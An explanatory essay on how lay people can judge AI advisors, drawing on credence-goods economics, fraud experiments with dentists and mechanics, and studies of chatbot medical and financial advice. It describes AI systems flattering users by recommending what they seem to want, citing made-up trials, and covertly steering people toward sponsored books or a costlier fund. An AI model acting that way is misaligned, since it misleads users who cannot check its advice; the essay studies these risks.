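# How Non-Experts Can Judge Whether an AI Advisor Is Competent and Honest

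## Advice that its recipient cannot check

People take advice on medicine, law, money and repairs because they do not know enough to settle such questions themselves, which also makes the advice hard for them to judge. An advisor is a person or AI system that gives an answer or recommends an action to someone who knows less. A novice is someone who cannot judge the advice from their own knowledge of the field, however clever they are. A law professor, for example, is usually a novice about spinal problems. Philosophers since Plato have asked how a novice could recognise an expert, and now call this the novice/expert problem. Since the 1970s, economists have studied markets where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs.

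For most of that time the advisor was a person, often with a licence and a local reputation, but now it is often a chatbot. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that one in four US adults use chatbots to diagnose symptoms, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 people in June 2026. Nearly all of those who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, though a satisfied user may still have received a wrong answer.

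### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which the buyer can inspect before paying, from experience goods, whose quality the buyer learns afterwards. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, illustrates the first with clothes, which a shopper can try on, and the second with wine. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving them, with repair services as the typical example.

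Even afterwards, the buyer does not find out whether the expert advised him well, because he sees what happened after the service but never what would have happened without it. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (2001) gives several examples. New brake shoes work just as well whether the mechanic replaced the old ones too early or in time. A patient who has lost a healthy appendix is as free of appendicitis as one who has lost a diseased one. A bad result is no better as a guide, since a wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up.

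Clients cannot check much of the professional advice they receive. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) lists doctors, lawyers, car mechanics, computer specialists and financial advisors among the sellers who know more than their customers both before and after the sale. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) explains when such sellers have a reason to exploit that advantage.

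People seldom discover bad advice of this kind unless somebody knows the right answer in advance. In a Swiss field experiment described in a review by Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, researchers sent one patient, who they knew needed no dental treatment, to 180 dentists. Fifty of them (27.8%) recommended treatment anyway, and they did so more often when the patient appeared to be of low socio-economic status. An ordinary patient would have had a filling without complaining. An older study in the same review found that people with a doctor in the family were substantially less likely to have surgery. This is weaker evidence, because doctors' relatives may differ from other patients in health or preferences, but it fits the idea that the recipient's knowledge affects the advice.

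A user can tell within minutes whether a chatbot's spreadsheet formula works, which makes the formula an experience good, one whose quality becomes clear with use. The same chatbot also gives advice she can't check, in the same window and the same tone. After seeing fifty formulas work, she may be just as confident in its answer about a mole on her arm, where she will get no such feedback.

### A patient asks about a back operation

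A patient has long-standing back pain, and a surgeon has recommended an operation. The patient has the surgeon's letter and the scan report, understands perhaps half of each, and asks an AI whether to go ahead.

Suppose the AI advises against the operation, she follows the advice, and a year later the pain has gone. Backs often improve by themselves, but she might have recovered in two months with the operation. Suppose instead that she has the operation and is still in pain. The operation may have been a mistake, or it may have spared her something worse. In either case, she sees only the result of the choice she made and cannot compare it with what would have happened otherwise.

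A single outcome reveals little, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 60 in 100 such patients recover within a year if they have the operation and 50 in 100 recover if they do not, and that the operation never prevents a recovery. Then 10 of every 100 patients who have the operation recover because of it. A patient who had the operation and recovered is one of the 60, so the probability that the operation made the difference is 10/60, or one in six. She will probably credit the operation anyway. A clinical trial can detect the ten-point difference because it compares groups of patients, but she sees only what happened to her own back.

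A patient might ask an AI about her surgeon's advice because she cannot judge it herself. If the AI disagrees with the surgeon, she has two recommendations she cannot judge, and if it agrees, she still does not know whether both are wrong.

### Competence and honesty

An AI can fail this patient by being incompetent or by being dishonest. Competence is how often an advisor's best judgement is right in a given field. Honesty is whether the advisor reports that judgement, including its doubts and the gaps in what it knows. Both come in degrees, and an advisor may be competent about spines but not about tax. A simple table shows the difference between competence and honesty, assuming that the operation would do the patient little good.

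| | **Honest** | **Dishonest** |
|---|---|---|
| **Competent** | The AI concludes that the operation would do little for her. It tells her this, and adds that it has read the scan report but has not seen the images. | The AI reaches the same conclusion but recommends the operation, because she sounds keen on it and training has rewarded agreement with users. |
| **Incompetent** | The AI misreads the scan report and concludes that she needs the operation. It recommends it, with a warning that it is often wrong about spinal surgery. | The AI has no basis for any conclusion. It recommends the operation firmly and supports this with a clinical trial that it has made up. |

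In three of the four cells, the patient receives the same wrong recommendation. Even if she learned that it was wrong, she would not know which fault had caused it, and the faults need different remedies. Better training data may fix an AI that misreads scan reports, but it won't fix one that reads them correctly and reports something else. Greater competence can make the second kind of AI more dangerous, because it will be better at choosing falsehoods that go undetected.

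Evidence that an AI advisor is competent is not evidence that it is honest. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, beat the passing score on official practice material for the US medical licensing examination by more than 20 points. This is evidence that the model can work out the correct answer to an exam question, but not that it will give a correct answer to a patient who is hoping for a different one. An honest advisor of modest competence can still be quite useful, because its warnings let the patient know when to look elsewhere.

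Citing the made-up trial was dishonest if the AI's best judgement was that it knew of no such trial, but it was an honest error if the AI had mistakenly learned that the trial was real. The patient cannot tell from the citation which of these happened.

### Louis XV and the dairy farmer

Someone who knows that she cannot judge advice might try to pay for a better advisor. John Wentworth argues in his essay *What Money Cannot Buy* that this often fails. His example is Louis XV of France, who was among the richest and most powerful people in the world and died of smallpox in 1774. That same year, an English dairy farmer, Benjamin Jesty, protected his wife and children from the disease by giving them cowpox, a mild infection caught from cattle. In a later post, *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, Wentworth adds that thousands of humoral experts, faith healers and others would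 have offered to protect the king from smallpox, and he could not have told the one real solution from the rest.

The argument behind the story has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A buyer gains from expertise only by picking, out of all those who claim to have the answer, someone who really has it.
2. A larger reward attracts quacks, and people who are sincerely mistaken, at least as strongly as it attracts those who know.
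3. A buyer who lacks the knowledge cannot tell a true claim from a false one.
4. So a larger reward does not improve the buyer's chance of getting the right answer.

As Wentworth puts it, knowledge becomes the bottleneck once money is plentiful. The first two premises are hard to dispute. The argument depends mainly on the third, and the history of smallpox in France gives it mixed support.

Louis XV had access to protection against smallpox. Physicians already practised inoculation, which meant deliberately infecting a healthy person with matter from a smallpox case. It was riskier than cowpox, but it worked. In the spring of 1756 the king's cousin, the Duke of Orleans, asked for permission to have his son and daughter inoculated. *Fire with Fire* recounts that the king would neither approve nor prohibit it, and Dr Théodore Tronchin came from Geneva to perform the operation. Inoculation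 had therefore reached the king's own family eighteen years before he died. His experts were little help, because the medical faculty in Paris argued over inoculation long and bitterly and in 1768 settled on what Hektoen International (2021) calls "quasi-toleration".

The third premise would lead us to expect a novice who faces divided experts to do nothing. But Catherine of Russia, who knew no more medicine than Louis did, had herself inoculated in October 1768 after Voltaire urged her to. She chose well, but relying on a philosopher without medical training is not a method to recommend.

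The dairy farmer's case is harder than the one most novices face. In 1774 his only evidence was a handful of treated relatives, and Edward Jenner did not publish his evidence for cowpox until 1798. Even an excellent physician might have turned the farmer away. The patient with the bad back is better off because other people could check the advice she receives, even though she can't.

The king could also have paid for each claimant to treat a group of volunteers, and had a clerk count how many later caught smallpox. This takes patience and arithmetic but no medical knowledge. The third premise therefore holds for a buyer who has nothing to go by except the claims themselves, and it is unclear how often novices are in that position. A patient already scheduled for back surgery is close to it, because they have limited time and cannot test competing advice on their own back.

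### How lay people rate medical answers

Such a patient can read the answer and form an impression of it. *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2025) tested how reliable these impressions are. An earlier preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), gives the details.

The researchers took 150 anonymous questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online platform where physicians answer questions from the public. They had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, answer the same questions. Four physicians then judged whether each AI answer was accurate by choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". From these ratings, the researchers classed 56% of the AI answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. They drew 30 answers from each class, added 30 of the doctors' answers, and showed each participant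 ten at random.

In one exchange, someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor replied that it would not, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube between the ribs. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". To a lay reader, GPT-3's reply may well sound more careful.

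In the first experiment, 98 participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for accurate AI answers and 50% for inaccurate ones, about what chance would produce. Their confidence was close to 4 out of 5, and no lower when they were wrong. Many actual users are also confident. In a 2026 survey by the health research organisation KFF, 56% of those who used AI for health advice at least monthly felt able to tell true from false in what chatbots told them, as ABC News reported in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026).

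The second experiment comes nearer to the patient's problem. Another 96 participants rated answers without knowing who or what had written them.

| | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
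| Understood the answer (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

Participants accepted the low-accuracy AI answers as valid 87% of the time and trusted them about as much as the doctors' answers. The accurate AI answers scored slightly higher than the inaccurate ones in every row, so lay readers may have some slight ability to tell them apart, but Shekar and colleagues report no significant difference between the two. Participants found both kinds of AI answer significantly easier to understand than the doctors' answers, and may have mistaken ease of reading for quality.

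The comparison with doctors is the weakest part of the study. The physicians who sorted the AI answers by accuracy knew that an AI had written them. When six other physicians rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the "low accuracy" labels may therefore reflect distrust of AI, and an answer could also get that label if most of the votes were "maybe". The doctors had written as volunteers on a forum, as Hedrih (2025) points out in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, and may not have given their best. These problems weaken the finding that participants rated poor AI answers as highly as doctors' answers. The finding that they rated good and poor AI answers almost the same is more telling, because those answers share a style and a source.

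The participants were also only imagining themselves as patients, and GPT-3 is far weaker than the models people now consult. Shekar and colleagues expect the result to carry over, since newer models still produce some false answers. A reader who believes everything will do better with a model that is seldom wrong, but only because the model is more accurate, and she will still believe its wrong answers as readily as its right ones.

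If a non-expert can learn so little from reading the answer, how else can she judge whether an AI advisor is competent and honest?

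## How a better-informed seller can cheat, and what stops it

A client who cannot judge an advisor's answer may still be able to work out what the advisor gains by giving it. Economists use such gains to predict when a better-informed seller will cheat, using only simple arithmetic on prices and costs. They developed the theory with mechanics and doctors in mind, and it applies only partly to AI.

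A seller who both diagnoses and treats a problem can cheat in three ways, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer illustrate with a leaking cooler in a car. Undertreatment means giving the client less than he needs, as when the mechanic changes a gasket although the cooler has failed. Overtreatment means giving him more than he needs, such as a new cooler when a new gasket would have stopped the leak. In overcharging, the mechanic replaces the gasket but bills for a new cooler.

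All three happen in practice. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer's review describes undercover visits to garages, which found that more than half of the repairs were unnecessary. In India, insurance agents on commission recommended a suitable life policy as rarely as 5% of the time. In Germany, secret shoppers took computers to repair shops and sometimes guessed at the fault. A wrong guess doubled the bill, while a correct one did not change it, so a customer who is unsure does better not to guess.

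Some of this may be honest error, since a mechanic who replaces a sound part could have misjudged it. Taxi rides in Athens give clearer evidence of cheating, because honest mistakes would not depend on what the passenger appears to know. On 348 rides taken by researchers, passengers who let the driver know they were strangers to the city got detours about twice as long as those of locals. Passengers who also seemed not to know the tariff were overcharged on 22% of rides, compared with 6% for other passengers.

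### A market in numbers

Dulleck and Kerschbamer's 2006 model reduces such a market to a few steps. The numbers here come from a later experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter.

1. The seller posts two prices, one for a small treatment and one for a big treatment.
2. The client sees the prices and decides whether to trade. If he stays away, he and the seller get 1.6 each.
3. The client's problem is big or small with probability one half. He does not know which, but the seller finds out for certain and at no cost.
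4. The seller gives one of the treatments. The big one costs her 6 and solves either problem, while the small one costs her 2 and solves only a small problem.
5. The seller charges one of the two prices. A solved problem is worth 10 to the client and an unsolved one is worth nothing.

A client who has agreed to trade cannot back out, and a solved problem does not show him which treatment he needed.

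Treating everyone correctly costs 4 on average and is worth 10, a gain of 6 per client. Giving everyone the small treatment costs 2 and solves half of the problems, so the gain is 5 − 2 = 3. Giving everyone the big treatment costs 6 and solves all of them, so the gain is 10 − 6 = 4. Both kinds of mistreatment therefore waste money as well as moving it from client to seller.

Now suppose several sellers compete for the same clients, prices are whole numbers, and each seller can serve more than one client. If nothing restrains the sellers, they give everyone the small treatment and charge the higher price, because the small treatment is always 4 cheaper to provide and no rule ties the bill to the work. Clients foresee this. Trading gives them an average of 5 minus the price, which beats the 1.6 they get by not trading only if the price is 3 or less. At 3, a seller earns 1 per client, so she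 needs at least two clients to earn more than she would by closing. Competition makes this possible. Big problems go untreated, and clients average 5 − 3 = 2.

With verifiability, the client can see which treatment the seller delivered, though not whether it was the one he needed, and pays its posted price. The seller therefore can't overcharge, and she compares only the mark-up on each treatment, which is its price minus its cost. At prices of 3 and 7, both mark-ups are 1. Since she earns the same from either treatment, the model assumes that she gives the right one. Clients pay 5 on average, always have their problem solved, and end up with 10 − 5 = 5.

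The client has to watch the gap between the prices as well as their level, because moving the price of the big treatment by one point in either direction lowers his average by three. If the seller cuts that price from 7 to 6, she looks cheaper, but she now earns nothing on the big treatment and 1 on the small one. She therefore gives everyone the small one, and the client's average falls to 5 − 3 = 2. If she raises the price to 8 instead, she earns more on the big treatment and gives it to everyone, so the client averages 10 − 8 = 2.

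Under liability, the seller must solve the problem, which rules out undertreatment. She uses the cheapest treatment that works, but always charges the higher price because the client cannot see which treatment she used. Competition brings that price down to 5. She loses 1 on each big problem and earns 3 on each small one, or 1 on average, and the client again gets 10 − 5 = 5. She technically overcharges everyone who has a small problem, but clients expect this and the price already allows for it, so it works like a flat fee.

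| | Price paid | Treatment given | Seller's average profit per client | Client's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rule | 3 | Small for everyone | 1 | 2 |
| Verifiability | 3 or 7 | The right one | 1 | 5 |
| Liability | 5 | The right one | 1 | 5 |

These are the most likely prices. In the full solution each seller posts them about 84% of the time and otherwise asks for more.

### What the result depends on

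With equal mark-ups, the seller earns the same whether or not she is honest, so the result relies on her choosing to be honest. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer list the other conditions: clients face the same risks and value a solution equally, both sides must go through with the deal, and either liability or verifiability holds. The model also assumes that clients know the seller's costs and that her diagnosis is free and always correct.

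Several of these conditions can easily fail. Without competition, a seller who must show her work would post prices of 6 and 10, which also have equal mark-ups. A client told he needs the big treatment would then gain 10 − 10 = 0 from it and would leave if he could, so the seller has a reason to distort the diagnosis. If clients do not know her costs, they cannot tell whether the mark-ups are equal. The review describes a 2016 model by Hilger in which sellers are then no longer always honest, because some gain by copying the prices of sellers with different costs.

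Assuming that diagnosis is free hides a conflict between honesty and competence. A seller who earns the same whatever she finds has no reason to lie, but also no reason to look carefully. In later models where diagnosis takes effort that the client cannot observe, the seller needs another incentive besides equal mark-ups, such as a penalty when the cheap treatment fails.

### An experiment with 936 students

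Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested the theory on 936 undergraduates, who earned 14 euros each on average. They varied liability, verifiability, competition between sellers, and whether clients could recognise a seller they had dealt with before, which made 16 versions of the market. Participants played in groups of four sellers and four clients for 16 rounds, and the software enforced the rules.

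The table shows the results when each client faced a single anonymous seller. Theory predicted no trade in the market with neither rule, and full trade with correct treatment in the other three.

| | Clients who traded | Undertreatment (of big problems) | Overcharging (of small problems) | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rule | 45% | 53% | 88% | 18% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | Impossible | 16% |
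| Liability | 82% | Impossible | 75% | 84% |
| Both | 82% | Impossible | Impossible | 81% |

Liability had a large effect, and verifiability had almost none. In the two markets without liability, clients averaged about 1 point a round, less than the 1.6 they would have received for not trading. They learned this slowly. After a round in which the seller had solved their problem, 57% of clients traded again, compared with 32% when she had not.

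Liability succeeded partly because the software did not let sellers undertreat. Sellers could still overtreat or overcharge, but this did little damage. Overtreatment stayed between 2% and 6% in all four markets. Overcharging was common but cost clients little, since the two prices were usually close together. Sellers charged higher prices under liability, so clients did pay for their protection.

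Competition lowered prices by about two points and drew more clients into every version of the market, but it did not reduce fraud. With neither rule, undertreatment rose from 53% to 73%, though that difference could be chance. Theory predicts that clients will get an average of 2 with neither rule, 5 with verifiability and 5 with liability. Under competition they got 1.21, 2.18 and 4.56, so the prediction was close for liability but much too high for verifiability.

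Letting clients recognise sellers helped little, and mainly where neither rule applied. There it raised trade from 45% to 63% and cut overcharging from 88% to 62%, but undertreatment stayed at about 56%. However, clients knew only their own history with each seller, and fraud that nobody detects cannot hurt a seller's reputation.

Even with neither rule in place, 27% of sellers gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds, although it cost them money. Students may behave better or worse than people who do this for a living. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite one laboratory experiment in which car mechanics were more prone to unnecessary repairs than other participants, and another in which medical students showed more concern for patients than students of other subjects.

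### Why seeing the treatment did not help

The theory depends on sellers posting equal mark-ups, but in the experiment they hardly ever did. Under verifiability, only about 4% of the price pairs had equal mark-ups, and about 95% rewarded undertreatment. The most popular pair was 6 for the small treatment and 8 for the big one, which earns the seller 4 on the small treatment but only 2 on the big one. The prices look fair because an honest seller and her client would each average 3 points. But if she always provides the more profitable treatment, her client pays 6 for an even chance of a cure, which is worth 5 − 6 = −1 to him. Clients who inferred the seller's incentives from the prices should have refused to trade, but clients traded half the time.

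Even when sellers chose equal mark-ups, they gave the big treatment for a small problem 40% of the time. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter explain this by how people compare their earnings with those of others. At prices of 4 and 8, the most common pair with equal mark-ups, a seller who gives the small treatment for a small problem earns 2 and her client gets 6. If she gives the big treatment, each of them gets 2. A seller who dislikes earning less than her client can therefore make their earnings equal, at no cost to herself, by giving him the big treatment when he does not need it.

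Liability still works when sellers have such motives, because a seller who wants to hurt her client can then only overtreat him, which loses her 4 points and doesn't change what he pays. This explanation was proposed after the results were known, but a later experiment supports it. Fewer than a quarter of the sellers in that experiment behaved as the standard theory of self-interest assumes, and the rest had various other motives, some generous and some spiteful.

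A fair-looking price is therefore poor protection. In the 2011 data, sellers treated buyers better when prices would split the gains equally, but this link disappeared in a follow-up where software set the prices at random. Honest sellers tend to choose fair prices, but a dishonest seller can post the same prices and still cheat.

### What it costs to lie

The original model assumes that sellers don't mind lying, although many people do. In *Overpricing and Fairness in Markets for Credence Services*, Vranceanu, Lamiraud and Bouhlel (2026) give each seller a private lying cost, measured in money. She calls a mild problem serious if the extra money she can charge exceeds this cost. Clients in the model refuse prices that leave the seller much better off than themselves, so she can charge more only if they believe that the treatment costs her more to provide. This limits lying to some extent,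 because the more sellers exaggerate, the less clients believe that a problem is serious and the less they will pay to have it treated.

An experiment tested this on 220 students at a French business school, half of them as sellers, over 24 rounds. Sellers were liable for leaving a serious problem unsolved, and in practice a heavy fine deterred them from doing so. Clients could not see the treatment, but they could refuse the offer. When sellers saw a mild problem, they called it serious but gave the cheap treatment about 62% of the time, and were fully honest about 30% of the time. Only about 6% of sellers never lied when they had the chance.

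Lying was lucrative for sellers. On a scale where a solved problem was worth 100, they asked for an average of 43 when they truthfully reported a mild problem and 64 when they falsely reported a serious one. They asked for 70 when the problem really looked serious. Clients accepted about 80% of offers.

Vranceanu and colleagues also expected sellers to lie more when the diagnosis was unreliable, but sellers lied equally often whether they mistook 0%, 5% or 20% of mild problems for serious ones. An experiment that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe did find more fraud when the diagnosis was uncertain, and participants achieved about 16% less of the possible gain. It is still unclear whether uncertainty about the facts encourages dishonesty.

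### Sellers who are not good at diagnosis

A seller may also give the wrong treatment because she does not know which one is right. *The role of diagnostic ability in markets for expert services* (Liu, Rasch and colleagues, 2025) extends the 2006 model to a seller who is either always right or right with probability *q*, between one half and one. The client can see the treatment but not how able the seller is.

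With the numbers used above, a seller who follows an unreliable diagnosis solves every small problem and a share *q* of the big ones, which is worth 5 + 5*q* on average. Her two kinds of error offset each other in cost, so the average cost stays at 4 and the total gain is 1 + 5*q*. Giving everyone the big treatment yields 4. If her diagnosis is right less than 60% of the time, a seller who honestly follows it therefore serves her clients worse than one who gives them all the big treatment.

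If clients knew how able each seller was, prices would reflect it and the market would work as well as the sellers' ability allowed. When clients do not know, a weak seller can charge the same prices as a strong one and earn as much, because her profit depends on the price and the cost of the treatment, and a wrong diagnosis changes neither. Clients then cannot judge competence from prices, and the strong seller in effect subsidises the weak one.

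Liu and colleagues show that such a market can still reach the best outcome but can also settle into worse ones. In one of these, both strong and weak sellers give every client the big treatment, because clients will not pay extra for a diagnosis they have no reason to trust. Making the weak sellers slightly better, or replacing some of them with strong ones, then changes nothing. The result is theoretical and the paper does not test it, but it suggests that more competent advisors help little while clients cannot recognise them.

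### When the seller is an AI

In AI advice, the seller is the company that trains the model or offers it to the public. This company collects the revenue and pays for the computing. If it trains the model, it also decides which answers to reward. The model is more like a mechanic whose habits depend on what the garage pays for.

An AI's answer can involve versions of all three kinds of fraud. The patient from the previous section, who asks an AI whether to have her back operation, is undertreated if she gets a few general paragraphs about back pain when her case called for a close reading of the scan report and some questions about her symptoms. She is overtreated if the answer sends her for two more scans and a specialist's opinion that she does not need. Overcharging would mean selling her access to an expensive model and answering with a cheaper one, or claiming to have checked the answer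 against current guidelines without doing so. She cannot see how much work went into the answer, so being able to read all of it only resembles verifiability.

In the 2006 model, the seller always knows what the client needs. An AI may not, so even with no reason to lie, it could still give the patient wrong advice. Like the weak seller who copies a strong one's prices, a chatbot can cost the same as another and sound just as sure while misreading scan reports far more often.

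The model also assumes many separate sellers, and some sellers in the experiment behaved well without any incentive. A client who met a bad one might therefore get a better one in the next round. But when one supplier answers millions of people and training has tilted its model towards recommending surgery, everyone who asks about surgery gets the tilted advice. A single supplier is much easier to investigate, though. Researchers needed 180 appointments to find out how often Swiss dentists overtreat, and the result reveals little about any particular dentist. They can put the same case to a chatbot 180 times in an afternoon, and what they learn applies to everyone who uses that version, provided that it answers researchers and patients the same way.

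The biggest departure from the model is the price. Many people pay nothing for an answer, or pay a monthly fee that does not depend on what they ask. This resembles the single price under liability, but that price worked only because the seller had to solve the problem. With a flat fee and no such duty, extra effort only raises the supplier's costs, so the model predicts the small treatment for everyone. Experiments on doctors' pay fit this prediction. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that a fixed fee per patient tends to produce undertreatment, while a fee for each service tends to produce overtreatment. A supplier that charges by the length of its answers would also have an incentive to overtreat.

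Free advice also gives a disappointed client less reason to leave. In the model, someone who gets the small treatment every time at no charge still averages 5, compared with 1.6 for staying away. The model overstates the value of free advice in one respect, because it counts an unsolved problem as zero and an unneeded treatment as harmless, whereas a needless back operation can leave a patient worse off.

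A client who sees prices of 6 and 8 and knows the costs can work out that the seller gains by undertreating him. A user of a free chatbot sees no prices for its different recommendations. If the supplier earns more from one answer than from another, the money comes from elsewhere, such as an advertiser or a later subscription, and the user can't tell from the answer how much it is.

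## Whose interests the advisor serves

A patient who knows nothing about spines can still find out that her surgeon earns a fee for each operation. In 2001, the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five sources of evidence for choosing between experts, and the fourth was the experts' interests and biases. These are among the easier things for a novice to learn, because they are mostly familiar facts about money and employment. They matter even when the expert is sincere, since a surgeon who gains from operating may come to believe that more patients need surgery.

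An advisor's interest in the outcome changes how strong a piece of evidence the recommendation is. Suppose that half of all patients with a certain kind of back pain need an operation. A surgeon with nothing to gain recommends it to 80% of those who need it and 20% of those who do not, so after his recommendation the probability that the patient needs it is 80%. A surgeon who gains from operating recommends it to 95% of those who need it and 60% of those who do not, so his recommendation raises the probability only to 95/155, or 61%. If he advises against operating, however, the probability falls to 5/45, or 11%, compared with 20% after the same advice from the first surgeon. To correct for the interest, the patient has to know which answer the surgeon gains from.

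### Several interests behind one answer

With a chatbot, it is harder to know whose interests the advice serves, because several parties can influence it. The developer that trains the model earns money from subscriptions and usage, so it may favour answers that bring people back. A business that deploys the model, such as a bank or a clinic, can add instructions that users normally don't see, including an instruction to favour its own products. Advertisers may pay to appear beside or within the answer. Training can also bias answers in ways that nobody chose. If the people who rate a model's answers during training prefer answers that agree with them, the model will tend to agree with its users.

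A clinic's chatbot might therefore lean towards surgery because of the clinic's instructions, and towards whatever the patient seems to want because of its training. If she sounds reluctant to have surgery, these influences conflict. She can look up how the clinic makes its money, but this won't tell her which influence affected her answer more.

Advertising is the easiest of these interests to see. As of May 2026, OpenAI showed ads below ChatGPT's answers to some users of its free tier and its low-cost Go plan, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). OpenAI says it labels these ads, keeps them visually separate and does not let them influence answers. Advertisers bid for the space in an auction that also depends on how well the ad fits the conversation. OpenAI judges the fit with a language model that uses several messages to infer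 what the user wants, as Osmundson explains in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026).

These ads have begun to reach subjects where users cannot check the advice. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, reported in August that OpenAI had changed its advertising rules four times since March, so a user who read the rules in spring might have been out of date by autumn.

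A user can see who paid for a labelled ad below an answer. An interest that shapes the answer itself is harder to notice, and suppliers have some reason not to point it out. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which people trusted an AI less after seeing an ad label on a product they had asked for, because the AI seemed less neutral. A supplier that labels its ads may therefore lose trust that a less open competitor keeps. Better models do not remove this conflict, because a model that understands a user's needs well gives her better help but also makes the advertising more valuable.

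### Choosing a book with a chatbot

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how far a chatbot can steer people if its supplier wants it to. The researchers asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, and each participant would receive the book they chose. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any steering and which books they thought the system had promoted.

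| | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

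Picking at random would result in a sponsored book 20% of the time. Putting sponsored books first made little difference, but persuasion nearly tripled the rate compared with the search page. Adding a warning and labels disclosed the chatbot's interest and which books it favoured, but the rate fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. Without labels, only 22% of those who used the persuasive chatbot reported any steering. Those who did notice it could usually name the promoted books.

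It is less clear that the steering harmed anyone. A test of harm needs a choice with a right answer, and books are a matter of taste. The sponsored books were also no worse on average, because the researchers had picked them at random. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept it about as often as the others. When the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points.

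### A bank's chatbot and two index funds

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), three economists at the University of Bayreuth, set up such a choice in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. Participants received an income of 100 units in each of six periods and decided each time how much to put into an index fund. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same fictitious index. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while fund B took 6 units and 3%.

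Since both funds follow the same index, only the fees matter. Someone who invests 100 per payment keeps (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.2 with fund A and (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.2 with fund B, before any gains or losses in the index. For someone who invests 45, the figures are 39.1 and 37.8. Fund A is better for payments up to 66 units and fund B for payments of 67 or more. Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund.

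Other investors exchanged messages with a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers told it to promote a randomly chosen fund. In one version, the chatbot came from the investor's bank. Another participant played the bank and received £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund. Investors knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not which fund would earn it. Human advisors worked under the same terms. About 300 investors faced each combination of advisor and promoted fund, except for professional advisors, who met only 200 investors in total.

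| Source of the advice | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted it | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no interest mentioned | 87% | 34% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90% | 35% |
| Lay person, interest disclosed | 80% | 49% |
| Professional financial advisor, interest disclosed | 82% | 38% |

The chatbot was competent. When the researchers simply asked the same model to name the better fund, it was right in 99% of 1,000 cases. With different instructions, it led almost two-thirds of investors to choose the worse fund. Even those who invested 67 units or more, who chose correctly 88% of the time on their own, did so only about 48% of the time with this advice. Investors rated their satisfaction slightly lower with bad advice than with good (3.75 against 4.08 on a five-point scale), but that difference would not help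 an individual investor recognise bad advice.

Greubel and colleagues expected the bank's interest to make investors more sceptical, but it made no measurable difference. The disclosure was weak because it didn't tell investors which fund paid the bank, so they could not correct for the interest as the patient could with her surgeon. They could still have given the chatbot's advice less weight. The stakes were also low. Given the experiment's probabilities, choosing the wrong fund cost an investor less than nine pence on average, and people may be more careful with a pension.

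The EU's AI Act requires even less disclosure than these investors received. Under Article 50, users must generally be told that they are dealing with an AI but, as Greubel and colleagues point out, not whose interests it serves. But under EU financial law, a firm that gives investment advice must manage its conflicts of interest and tell clients if it recommends only from a restricted range of products. Greubel and colleagues also suggest checking the recommendations themselves. Under their rule, a firm could not recommend a product if an equivalent one was sure to leave the client at least as well off and sometimes better off, unless the firm documented a reason specific to that client. This would catch the worse fund, but it would seldom help with back operations, where hardly any option is better in every case.

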